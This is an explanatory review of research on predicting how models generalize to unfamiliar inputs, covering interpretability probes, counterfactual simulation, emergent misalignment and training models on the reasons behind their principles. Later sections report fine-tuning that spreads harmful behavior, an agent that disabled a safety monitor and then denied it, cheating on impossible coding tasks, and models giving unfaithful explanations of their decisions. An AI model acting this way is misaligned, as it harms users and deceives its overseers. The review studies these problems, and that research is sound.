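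It is unclear why a network would develop a pattern that works against its own rule. Sign-matching heads were more common with weight decay, so they are probably not leftovers from early training. Li and colleagues suggest that they may be a side effect of learning to nest, or that they work on familiar strings but malfunction on new ones. The new strings all end with equal totals, so a sign-matching head attends to the positions where nothing is wrong, which could make an invalid string look valid.

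Ablating attention by spreading it evenly lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6 percentage points on average, but it often changed the judgments of new strings substantially. Across networks, the two effects had a correlation of just 0.24, so ablation on familiar strings revealed little about which parts of a network mattered on new ones. One possible reason is that networks contain backup circuits that make up for the loss on familiar inputs but fail on others.

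### Networks that form English questions

The second population was 79 language models, each with six layers and about 19 million parameters, that differed essentially only in their random seeds. They learned to turn statements into questions. For example, "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" becomes "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" Two rules fit the training data: move the first auxiliary verb to the front, or move the main clause's auxiliary to the front.

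The rules produce different questions from "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move." Moving the main auxiliary gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?", while moving the first one gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" All 79 models were perfect on familiar sentences, but on sentences like this one they again split into two clusters.

Li and colleagues looked for attention heads in the first three layers that put more than 20% of their attention on the main auxiliary in at least 80% of familiar sentences. Of the 79 models, 59 had at least one. About 76% of these models mostly moved the main auxiliary in new sentences, compared with about 40% of the models without such a head. The attention pattern therefore helps predict behavior on new sentences, but much less than it does in the bracket networks.

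Its meaning is also less certain than its name, "main auxiliary-detecting", suggests. In the familiar sentences, the main auxiliary is always the first one, so a head that attends to the first auxiliary would look the same. Disabling these heads changed the average score on new sentences by less than one percentage point and left accuracy on familiar sentences perfect, so the predictive pattern neither measurably supported nor suppressed the rule.

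### Predicting which answers are correct

A user of a language model usually has only one model and wants to know which of its answers to trust. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, studied this problem with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and five tasks:

- finding the name that appears only once in a short story
- deciding whether a price lies between two limits
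- naming the country a city is in
- answering multiple-choice questions on many subjects (the MMLU test)
- obeying an instruction to pretend not to know the Harry Potter books

They changed each task's prompts in two ways that should not affect how to solve it, for a total of ten kinds of shift. The changes included adding typos, using a different currency symbol and rephrasing the question. They then tried to predict whether each answer was right.

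One method uses confidence scores, which are based on the probabilities the model gives to the tokens of its answer. Another is a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal vectors for right and wrong answers. A third proposed method, counterfactual simulation, checks whether the model has used the same mechanism as in familiar cases.

The task with names shows how it works. In "Alice and Bob were working at the school. Bob decided to give a book to", the right answer is Alice. The model has to work out whether the name that isn't repeated came first or second, and earlier research had found that it stores this position internally. The method then has these steps:

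- Collect familiar prompts that the model answers correctly.
- Find the part of the internal vector that holds the position. A search procedure called Distributed Alignment Search adjusts a set of directions in the vector until copying only that part from one prompt to another changes the answer as expected.
- Take a new prompt, for example one with Chinese names, to which the model has answered with the first name.
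- Copy the same part of its vector into a familiar prompt, such as "Carol and Dan were working at the office. Carol decided to give a pen to". The usual answer is Dan, the second name.
- Check whether the answer changes to Carol. If the copied part really holds "first", it should.
- Repeat this with several familiar prompts. The more often the answer changes as expected, the more likely it is that the model's answer to the new prompt was right.

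The reasoning is that a model is more likely to be right when it reaches an answer through the mechanism that has worked before. If it reaches the answer another way, the copied part may not hold a clear position, and the results will be inconsistent.

In this method, the expected position can come from either the model's own answer or the prompt. If it comes from the model's answer, the check could miss a clear but wrong position, because the copied value would agree with the wrong answer. If it comes from the prompt, whoever runs the check must already know the right answer, so in this task they could compare that answer with the model's directly.

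### Confidence scores, probes and simulation compared

Counterfactual simulation gave the best predictions for eight of the ten shifts. The table shows the AUROC for six of them. Here, AUROC is the probability of ranking a right answer above a wrong one. For confidence, the table shows the best of four versions.

| Shift | Confidence | Probe at the last token of the prompt | Counterfactual simulation |
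|---|---|---|---|
| Names: Chinese names | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Prices: different currency symbol | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Cities: prompt in another language | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Cities: different examples in the prompt | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Multiple choice: misleading extra option | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Harry Potter: rephrased question | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

The probe's results show why methods need to be tested on changed inputs. On familiar price questions, the probe scored 0.96 and simulation 0.91. With a different currency symbol, the probe fell to 0.63 and simulation only to 0.86. The feature the probe detected correlated with correct answers on the familiar prompts, but only weakly on the changed ones.

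Simulation's advantage over confidence scores grew as the model made more mistakes. In one experiment, the prompt gave two example cities from the same country before asking about a third city elsewhere. With examples from Vietnam, the model's accuracy fell only from 90% to 89%, and simulation and the best confidence score both reached 0.93. With examples from Suriname, accuracy fell to 72%. Simulation still scored 0.93, but the best confidence score dropped to 0.74.

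Huang and colleagues conclude that confidence scores work better than simulation on tasks that depend mainly on memorized facts, such as the cities and multiple-choice questions. Their figures only partly support this. Confidence scores did slightly better on familiar multiple-choice questions (0.81 versus 0.79), but simulation did better on cities, with familiar prompts and after both shifts.

Simulation is still likely to have trouble with memorized facts. Questions about law and algebra share little beyond the multiple-choice format, so the only mechanism the researchers could use was the one that selects an option's position. Checking this mechanism can show that the model has clearly chosen option C, but not whether the fact behind the choice is correct. When a model answers from a lookup table, its answers may share no computation that researchers could check.

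The method also needs a known mechanism for each task and several extra runs of the model for every prediction. Its search procedure assumes that the relevant information lies along straight directions in the internal vectors. The researchers chose shifts that clearly lowered accuracy, and they tested sets with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. In ordinary use, wrong answers may be much rarer, so the method could have the same AUROC but raise many more false alarms for each error it catches.

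### Does a predictive feature have to be causal?

The two studies seem to disagree about what makes a feature useful for prediction. Huang and colleagues argue that only features the model uses to produce its answers reliably indicate how it will behave. Li and colleagues, however, predicted behavior from patterns that had no measurable effect or worked against the predicted rule.

The disagreement arises partly because the researchers asked different questions. Li and colleagues compared many networks to find out which rule each had learned. A side effect of learning a rule is enough to identify it, as long as networks that learn the rule usually develop the side effect too. They point out that in genetics, red hair can help predict how a person responds to painkillers without causing the response. Huang and colleagues compared many inputs given to one model. Their method needs a feature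 that changes when the model handles a particular input badly, and a feature the model uses to compute its answer is a natural candidate.

The studies also tested causes differently. One disabled a pattern to see whether the network still followed the rule, while the other copied a value to see whether the answer changed to match. Disabling a sign-matching head changes the network's judgments, so the head has a causal effect, but in the opposite direction from the prediction. The question-forming networks are a clearer counterexample to the view that useful features must be causal, although backup circuits might have hidden the effect of disabling their heads.

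A feature's causal effect on the answer is also not enough to make it a good predictor of correctness. Huang and colleagues found features in early layers that strongly controlled the answer but were poor at predicting whether it was right. They suggest that the model computes these features easily in every case, even when a later step goes wrong.

Neither approach is ready for general use. The method from the bracket study requires a set of comparable networks and a good idea of which rules they might have learned. Li and colleagues expect single attention heads to be less informative in larger models. Counterfactual simulation requires knowing how the model solves the task, which researchers have worked out for only a few tasks.

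### Predicting transfer in image models

Correlational measures can also be useful when researchers know little about a network's mechanism. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) measured how image classifiers represent familiar pictures. The internal vectors for each category of pictures form a cloud of points. The main measures were the cloud's effective dimension, which is roughly the number of directions it spreads in, and a related measure of how efficiently the network compresses the differences between pictures in the same category.

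In networks trained on CIFAR10, lower values were associated with worse results on new categories, even when accuracy on the original categories was nearly the same. The researchers tested new categories by freezing the network and training only a new final layer.

They then applied the measures to pairs of publicly available ImageNet models with the same architecture but different training. When the measures favored one version, that version performed better on new data sets in 73% of 126 comparisons. The version with the higher ImageNet accuracy performed better only 37% of the time.

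This success is weaker than it appears. In the published results, the measures favored the version with lower ImageNet accuracy in 13 of 14 pairs. Always choosing that version would have been right about 67% of the time without looking inside any network.

The measures also didn't work for every kind of shift. Ordinary test accuracy was the best predictor for noisy or otherwise corrupted pictures of familiar categories.

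### Tests on larger models

Huang and colleagues did little testing on larger models. They tried counterfactual simulation on a Llama model with 13 billion parameters, but only for familiar prompts about cities. They left out a 70-billion-parameter model because of the computation it would have required.

In the closest test on larger models, *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (Campos, Klassert and Ulges, 2026), Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b wrote programs and then judged, with a single "Yes" or "No", whether each program was correct. Their verdicts were only 57% to 74% accurate, with right and wrong programs weighted equally. The researchers tried to predict which verdicts were right.

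They compared four methods. Besides confidence, an ordinary probe and counterfactual simulation, they used a probe restricted to the part of the internal vector that controls the verdict. They developed each method on programs in Python, C++ or Java and then tested it on programs in another of these languages. These are the average AUROC scores:

| Method | Qwen3-Coder, same language | Qwen3-Coder, new language | gpt-oss, same language | gpt-oss, new language |
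|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Ordinary probe | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| Probe on the controlling part | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

With Qwen3-Coder, the restricted probe significantly outperformed the better of the two methods that don't use the controlling part, by about 0.04 on average in a new language. With gpt-oss, no causal method had a significant advantage. Much of the advantage with Qwen3-Coder came from recognizing programming problems on which the model's judgment was unreliable. None of the trained methods was good at distinguishing correct verdicts from incorrect ones on programs for the same problem.

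Switching to a different set of programming problems was harder than switching languages. Campos and colleagues developed the methods for Qwen3-Coder on algorithm puzzles, then tested them on practical tasks that use software libraries. Both causal methods scored slightly below chance, at 0.45 and 0.49, while confidence scored 0.55. In the opposite direction, the causal methods scored 0.68 and 0.70, about the same as confidence at 0.67.

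Campos and colleagues also found clear evidence that part of a model's internal vector can control an answer without indicating whether it is right. In some layers of gpt-oss, copying the selected part of the vector from one program to another produced the intended verdict more than 90% of the time. Yet this part was no better than randomly chosen parts of the same size at predicting whether verdicts were correct in a new language. In Qwen3-Coder, layers with similar control over the verdict did help with prediction. A feature's control over a verdict is therefore a poor guide to whether it will reveal mistakes.

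The *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* builds on both lines of work and sets a harder test. Contestants receive an olympiad-level problem that a model has solved, and must predict whether the model will also solve altered versions of it. They can use the model's internals as well as its outputs. In the organizers' first trials with an 8-billion-parameter model, predictions from a probe were right up to 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A method based on the model's confidence while it reasoned reached 69%.

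## What this implies for trusting a model on unfamiliar inputs

No method in the last section can reliably tell the user of a large model which unfamiliar inputs it will get wrong. People therefore have to infer how a model will behave from how it did on their tests. The step from "it works on our tests" to "it will work there" combines four claims:

- The model computes its answers with a rule.
- The rule is the one its designers intended.
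- The same mechanism runs on the new input.
- Nothing else in the model overrides the result.

If each of the four claims is 90% likely given those above it, the probability that all four hold is only 0.9⁴, or about 66%. An answer can still be right when a claim fails. For example, a network that only counts brackets correctly accepts `(())`.

### How each claim can fail

Correct answers on inputs that stored answers can't cover, such as much longer sequences, are evidence that a model uses a rule. In small networks, researchers can sometimes identify the computation directly, as they did for modular addition. Ordinary held-out accuracy is weaker evidence, since Shintani's program, which used stored single-column steps, also passed a held-out test.

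A test can show that a model learned the intended rule only if it includes inputs on which the plausible rules give different answers. This approach fails when nobody has thought of the rule the model learned. In the card game, models trained with a king always worth 10 looked competent until a prompt gave the king another value.

Counterfactual simulation can support the claim that the same mechanism runs on a new input, as can checking that every sum inside the network stays within its training range. But small changes can make a mechanism fail, as when Yudin moved sums in the text eight characters to the right. The change can also be outside the text. For example, developers often run a language model inside a scaffold, software that lets it use tools and act over many steps. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) points out that current safety training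 assumes good behavior will carry over to real situations and to models with scaffolds, and describes the assumption about scaffolds as the more neglected of the two.

Finally, researchers can look for competing mechanisms by ablating parts of a network or reading its intermediate results. They have to do this on the new kind of input, because a competing mechanism may have no visible effect on familiar inputs. In *Reason to Rote*, for example, a network's last layer often replaced a correct digit with a memorized error.

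### What each kind of evidence costs

| Evidence | What it can show | What it requires | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests on which rival rules disagree | Which of the known rules a model follows | Someone to think of the rules and build the inputs | Any model that people can query |
| Coverage calculations | Which inputs pattern matching can reach | The full training data and a task made of separable fragments | Small artificial tasks so far |
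| Internal analysis | Whether a known mechanism runs on an input, and what competes with it | Access to the parameters and a good idea of the mechanism | A few tasks, mostly in smaller models |
| Formal guarantees | That errors stay below a limit for all inputs of some kind | Assumptions about the architecture, data and training | Simple architectures and idealized learners |

Tests usually take the least work, but finding the rival rules takes luck or insight. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the task of judging whether one sentence implies another. In popular data sets for this task, models can get many answers right from only one of the two sentences. Later work found that models trained on both sentences don't necessarily use this shortcut. A shortcut in the data is therefore a reason to test whether a model uses it,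 but doesn't show what the model has learned.

A coverage calculation can identify likely failures before anyone trains a model. Coverage doesn't guarantee success, though, because networks did poorly even on covered inputs when the training data contained little evidence for the swap.

Formal guarantees can be relied on only where their assumptions hold. The bounds on training length, for example, mostly concern idealized learners. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) extends learning theory from unseen examples to unseen requirements. Its framework, Aligned-PAC learning, starts with a family of proxies, which are partial measures of what the designers want. Each proxy has its own loss function, distribution of examples and limit on acceptable loss. The theory concerns how many proxies a learner must see to do well on the whole family.

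Testing a finished model on randomly drawn requirements gives evidence about the rest of the family they came from. Suppose the model would fail 5% of the requirements in a family. The chance that it passes 60 of them, drawn at random, is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. Passing all 60 is therefore good evidence that the model would fail fewer than 5%, as long as nobody trained or selected it on those 60. It is not evidence about requirements outside the family. *Alignment via Generalization* acknowledges that its guarantees have the same limit, since they depend on assumptions that connect the observed proxies to the unobserved ones.

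### Should interpretation count as evaluation?

Lee and colleagues argue that two models can get the same scores for different reasons. They set three standards for explanations of how a model reaches its answers. An explanation must be falsifiable if people want to use it to repair a model, reproducible if they want to detect bad reasoning behind plausible answers, and predictive if they want to anticipate failures.

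Their main example is a neuron in a translation model. The English sentence "The doctor lost a stethoscope" doesn't give the doctor's gender, but the Spanish translation needs one, and the model produces the masculine "el doctor". If every doctor in the training data was a man and every man was a doctor, a neuron that triggers "el" could detect either doctors or men. Detecting doctors would mean that the model infers gender from a profession, which may be an unwanted bias, while the neuron's role would imply no such bias if it detects men.

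No sentence from the training data can distinguish between these two readings, just as no training string distinguished counting from nesting. Lee and colleagues conclude that only the readings' different predictions for out-of-distribution sentences can decide between them. This also limits their proposal, because an interpretation needs much the same tests as the model it describes. Researchers can still use the interpretation to decide which tests to build, in this case with sentences about female doctors and about men in other jobs.

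A more basic objection is that current methods don't meet the standards. This is how the researchers themselves rate four of them:

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders, which describe internal vectors with a few features from a long list | maybe | no | maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models, which work out concepts named by experts before they answer | yes | maybe | no |
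| Attention patterns | no | no | no |
| Probes | maybe | yes | maybe |

The marks are low partly because a feature's meaning can change with the input. Researchers used chat conversations to find a feature linked to refusing requests, but it didn't carry over to ordinary web text. Some of the ratings are debatable. Attention patterns did help predict which rule the bracket networks followed, and probes get a "yes" for reproducibility even though the probe for price questions became much less accurate when only the currency symbol changed.

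### Does an explanation of one model apply to another?

Developers replace their models often, so an explanation is more useful if it also holds for the next one. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, lists five ways in which circuits in two models can correspond:

- They do the same job.
- They form at similar points in training.
- They sit in similar layers.
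- They interact with other components in similar ways.
- They occupy similar regions in the space of parameters or internal vectors.

Trott tested timing and position with 1-back heads, which are attention heads that focus on the token just before the current one. In a text of *n* tokens, a head's score is the average attention that each token pays to its predecessor:

*R* = (1 / (*n* − 1)) · Σ *A*(*i*, *i* − 1), for *i* from 2 to *n*.

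The study covered nine random seeds for each of four Pythia models, with 14 million to 410 million parameters. In all four sizes, the heads emerged after roughly 1,000 training steps. Their position was less consistent, and in the smallest model they tended to form in layer 3 or 4, depending on the seed.

The agreement in timing is weaker evidence than it looks. The curves for different model sizes had an average correlation of 0.95, but any two curves that rise at about the same time correlate strongly. Trott also measured only where the heads attend, not what they contribute to the output.

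Trott considers the objection that 1-back heads are very simple and the models closely related, and replies that this makes them a minimum test, which claims about mechanisms should pass if they carry over at all. Another objection is that automated tools could soon analyze every new model from scratch. Trott replies that researchers would still need a theory to make sense of the similarities and differences. That is a good defense of the research, but it doesn't help someone decide whether to trust a particular model. They need evidence about that model, because bracket networks that differed only in their random starting weights could follow different rules.

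### When a model generalizes too broadly

Most of the failures described so far involve models that generalize too little, but a model can also generalize too much. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a safety-trained language model on harmless coding requests paired with answers that contained hidden security flaws. The model then sometimes gave harmful answers to unrelated prompts such as "I am bored". Matched control data did not have this effect. Later studies produced the same behavior by fine-tuning on bad medical advice and risky financial advice.

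At least two rules fit such data: "write insecure code" and "give harmful answers". *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Soligo and colleagues, which found that training reaches the second, broader rule much more easily than the narrow one, by measures of efficiency and stability. This resembles the circuit efficiency argument, except that here the more general rule is the harmful one.

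Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues studied what determines how far the harm spreads, mostly in Qwen models with 32 billion parameters:

- **Training loss:** Misalignment usually grew as the loss on the narrow data fell. The researchers tried different learning-rate schedules to find a run that learned the data equally well but stayed better aligned. With more than 200 test questions, the largest such advantage was only about 2 to 5 points out of 100.
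- **The model before fine-tuning:** Its internal vectors for the test questions predicted 20% to 50% of the variation in how harmless the answers to those questions would be after fine-tuning.
- **Overlap between prompts:** Fine-tuning moved the vectors for training prompts and test questions in similar directions. The more a test question's vector overlapped with those of the training prompts, the more similar the shift was.

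The overlap result suggests that new behavior spreads from one prompt to another partly according to how similarly the model represents the two prompts. This relationship was strong in a middle layer and much weaker in the last layer.

They also fine-tuned models on chemistry answers that people had written for a question-and-answer site. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but even the most upvoted answers caused some. This complicates the explanation, because part of the effect may come from fine-tuning itself weakening earlier safety training, whatever the data contain.

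In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) question how robust the phenomenon is. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. At regular intervals during each stage, they asked the model eight harmless questions 50 times each and had another model judge the answers.

The researchers reproduced emergent misalignment. At first, about 40 safe examples seemed to cure it, and the model then resisted the second round of risky advice. But the safe answers in the data were much longer than the risky ones. When they matched the lengths, the rapid cure largely disappeared and they could misalign the model again. They also looked for a sudden turn in the fine-tuned parameters, which earlier work had linked to the start of misalignment. They found one, but it did not coincide with the change in behavior and did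 not recur in later stages.

These results weaken claims about quick cures and internal warning signs more than the basic finding of emergent misalignment. Rao and colleagues show that a surface property such as answer length can look like a lasting change in a model's values, but they say they don't show that emergent misalignment is absent.

Broad generalization can also help a model's designers. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) replaced 5% of an OpenAI model's usual reinforcement learning data with conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty, fairness and caution. On 53 separate safety and health evaluations, the resulting model scored an average of 9.1 percentage points higher than a model trained for the same amount of computation on the usual data alone. It did better on 44 of the evaluations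 and significantly worse on three.

In a stricter test, all the new conversations were about health. The model still improved on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health. For example, its score for not cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 0.136 to 0.400. These evaluations covered new subjects, but some of the traits they measure, such as honesty, are close to those that training had rewarded. So the result is better evidence that a trait carries over to new subjects than that learning one good trait leads to others.

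### Teaching reasons instead of examples

Training a model on insecure code or honest health advice affects its behavior well beyond those subjects, so developers need some control over which broader lesson it learns. One proposal is to teach the reasons for good conduct along with examples of it.

On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, around five values: be faithful to what people intend, minimize harm, be honest and open, support people's own choices, and act with care. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the purpose is good judgment in situations that a model's instructions don't address. The company is exploring training methods meant to teach models why the principles matter.

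OpenAI's announcement describes an aim and doesn't show that the method works. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI says its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. The week before, the company had made public a case in which an agent took out a safety monitor and afterward denied it.

The Spec also limits how freely a model should generalize from what people tell it. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the Spec warns against following instructions only literally, but also against privately deciding what someone "really" wants. Mowshowitz's main new criticism is that many of the added examples don't teach a model what to do in hard cases, because their answers are overdetermined. If honesty, care and harm minimization all support the same answer, the example can't show which should take priority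 when they conflict.

Even realistic examples of good conduct can be ambiguous. Suppose a model sees many conversations in which an assistant asks before deleting a file. It could learn to ask about files, to ask before any step it can't undo, or to ask about everything. Including a reason for asking, such as that people may lose work they can't recover, favors the second rule.

Anthropic proposes a method called model spec midtraining. Between pretraining and fine-tuning, the model trains on varied synthetic documents that discuss what its specification contains and why. Fine-tuning on examples then teaches it to act on the specification's principles. The hypothesis is that examples alone don't settle which generalization is intended, especially when the principles are complex.

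Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog also reports that one kind of training reduced the rate of harmful actions on the company's tests of models working as agents, but did not improve results on separate automated audits. Anthropic calls such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much overall. Other material, such as documents about the principles Anthropic sets for its Claude models and stories about AIs that behave admirably, improved alignment even though it looked nothing like the tests. Examples of good behavior were often not enough. Teaching Claude to explain why some actions are better than others was among the most effective methods.

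This is the most direct support for teaching reasons, but a fair comparison would need equally varied data for both methods. More varied data closed most of the apparent gap between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and could narrow the gap here too. Jagadeesh and colleagues also show that a model can generalize broadly from rewards for good conduct, without training on explanations of why that conduct is good.

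*Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) tests a related skill, applying principles that a model first sees in its prompt. The researchers trained five models to reason about whether an answer fits the given principles. On principles left out of training, judges preferred the trained models' answers in 82.5% to 94.7% of comparisons with a method that only put the principles in the system prompt. When the prompt also asked for this kind of reasoning, judges preferred the trained models' answers in 66.8% to 86.9% of comparisons. The advantage extended to medical and financial principles. Training beat prompting in these comparisons, but none of them compared training on reasons with training on examples.

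A model may also be able to state a principle without acting on it, so a good explanation of a rule is weak evidence that the model will follow the rule. *Self-CTRL* (2026) reports that language models often break their stated principles when they respond to users, and often explain their decisions in ways that don't match how they made them. It uses reinforcement learning to change either the explanations to fit the behavior or the behavior to fit the stated rules. Changing the behavior made models follow their own safety rules more closely without making them refuse too many requests.
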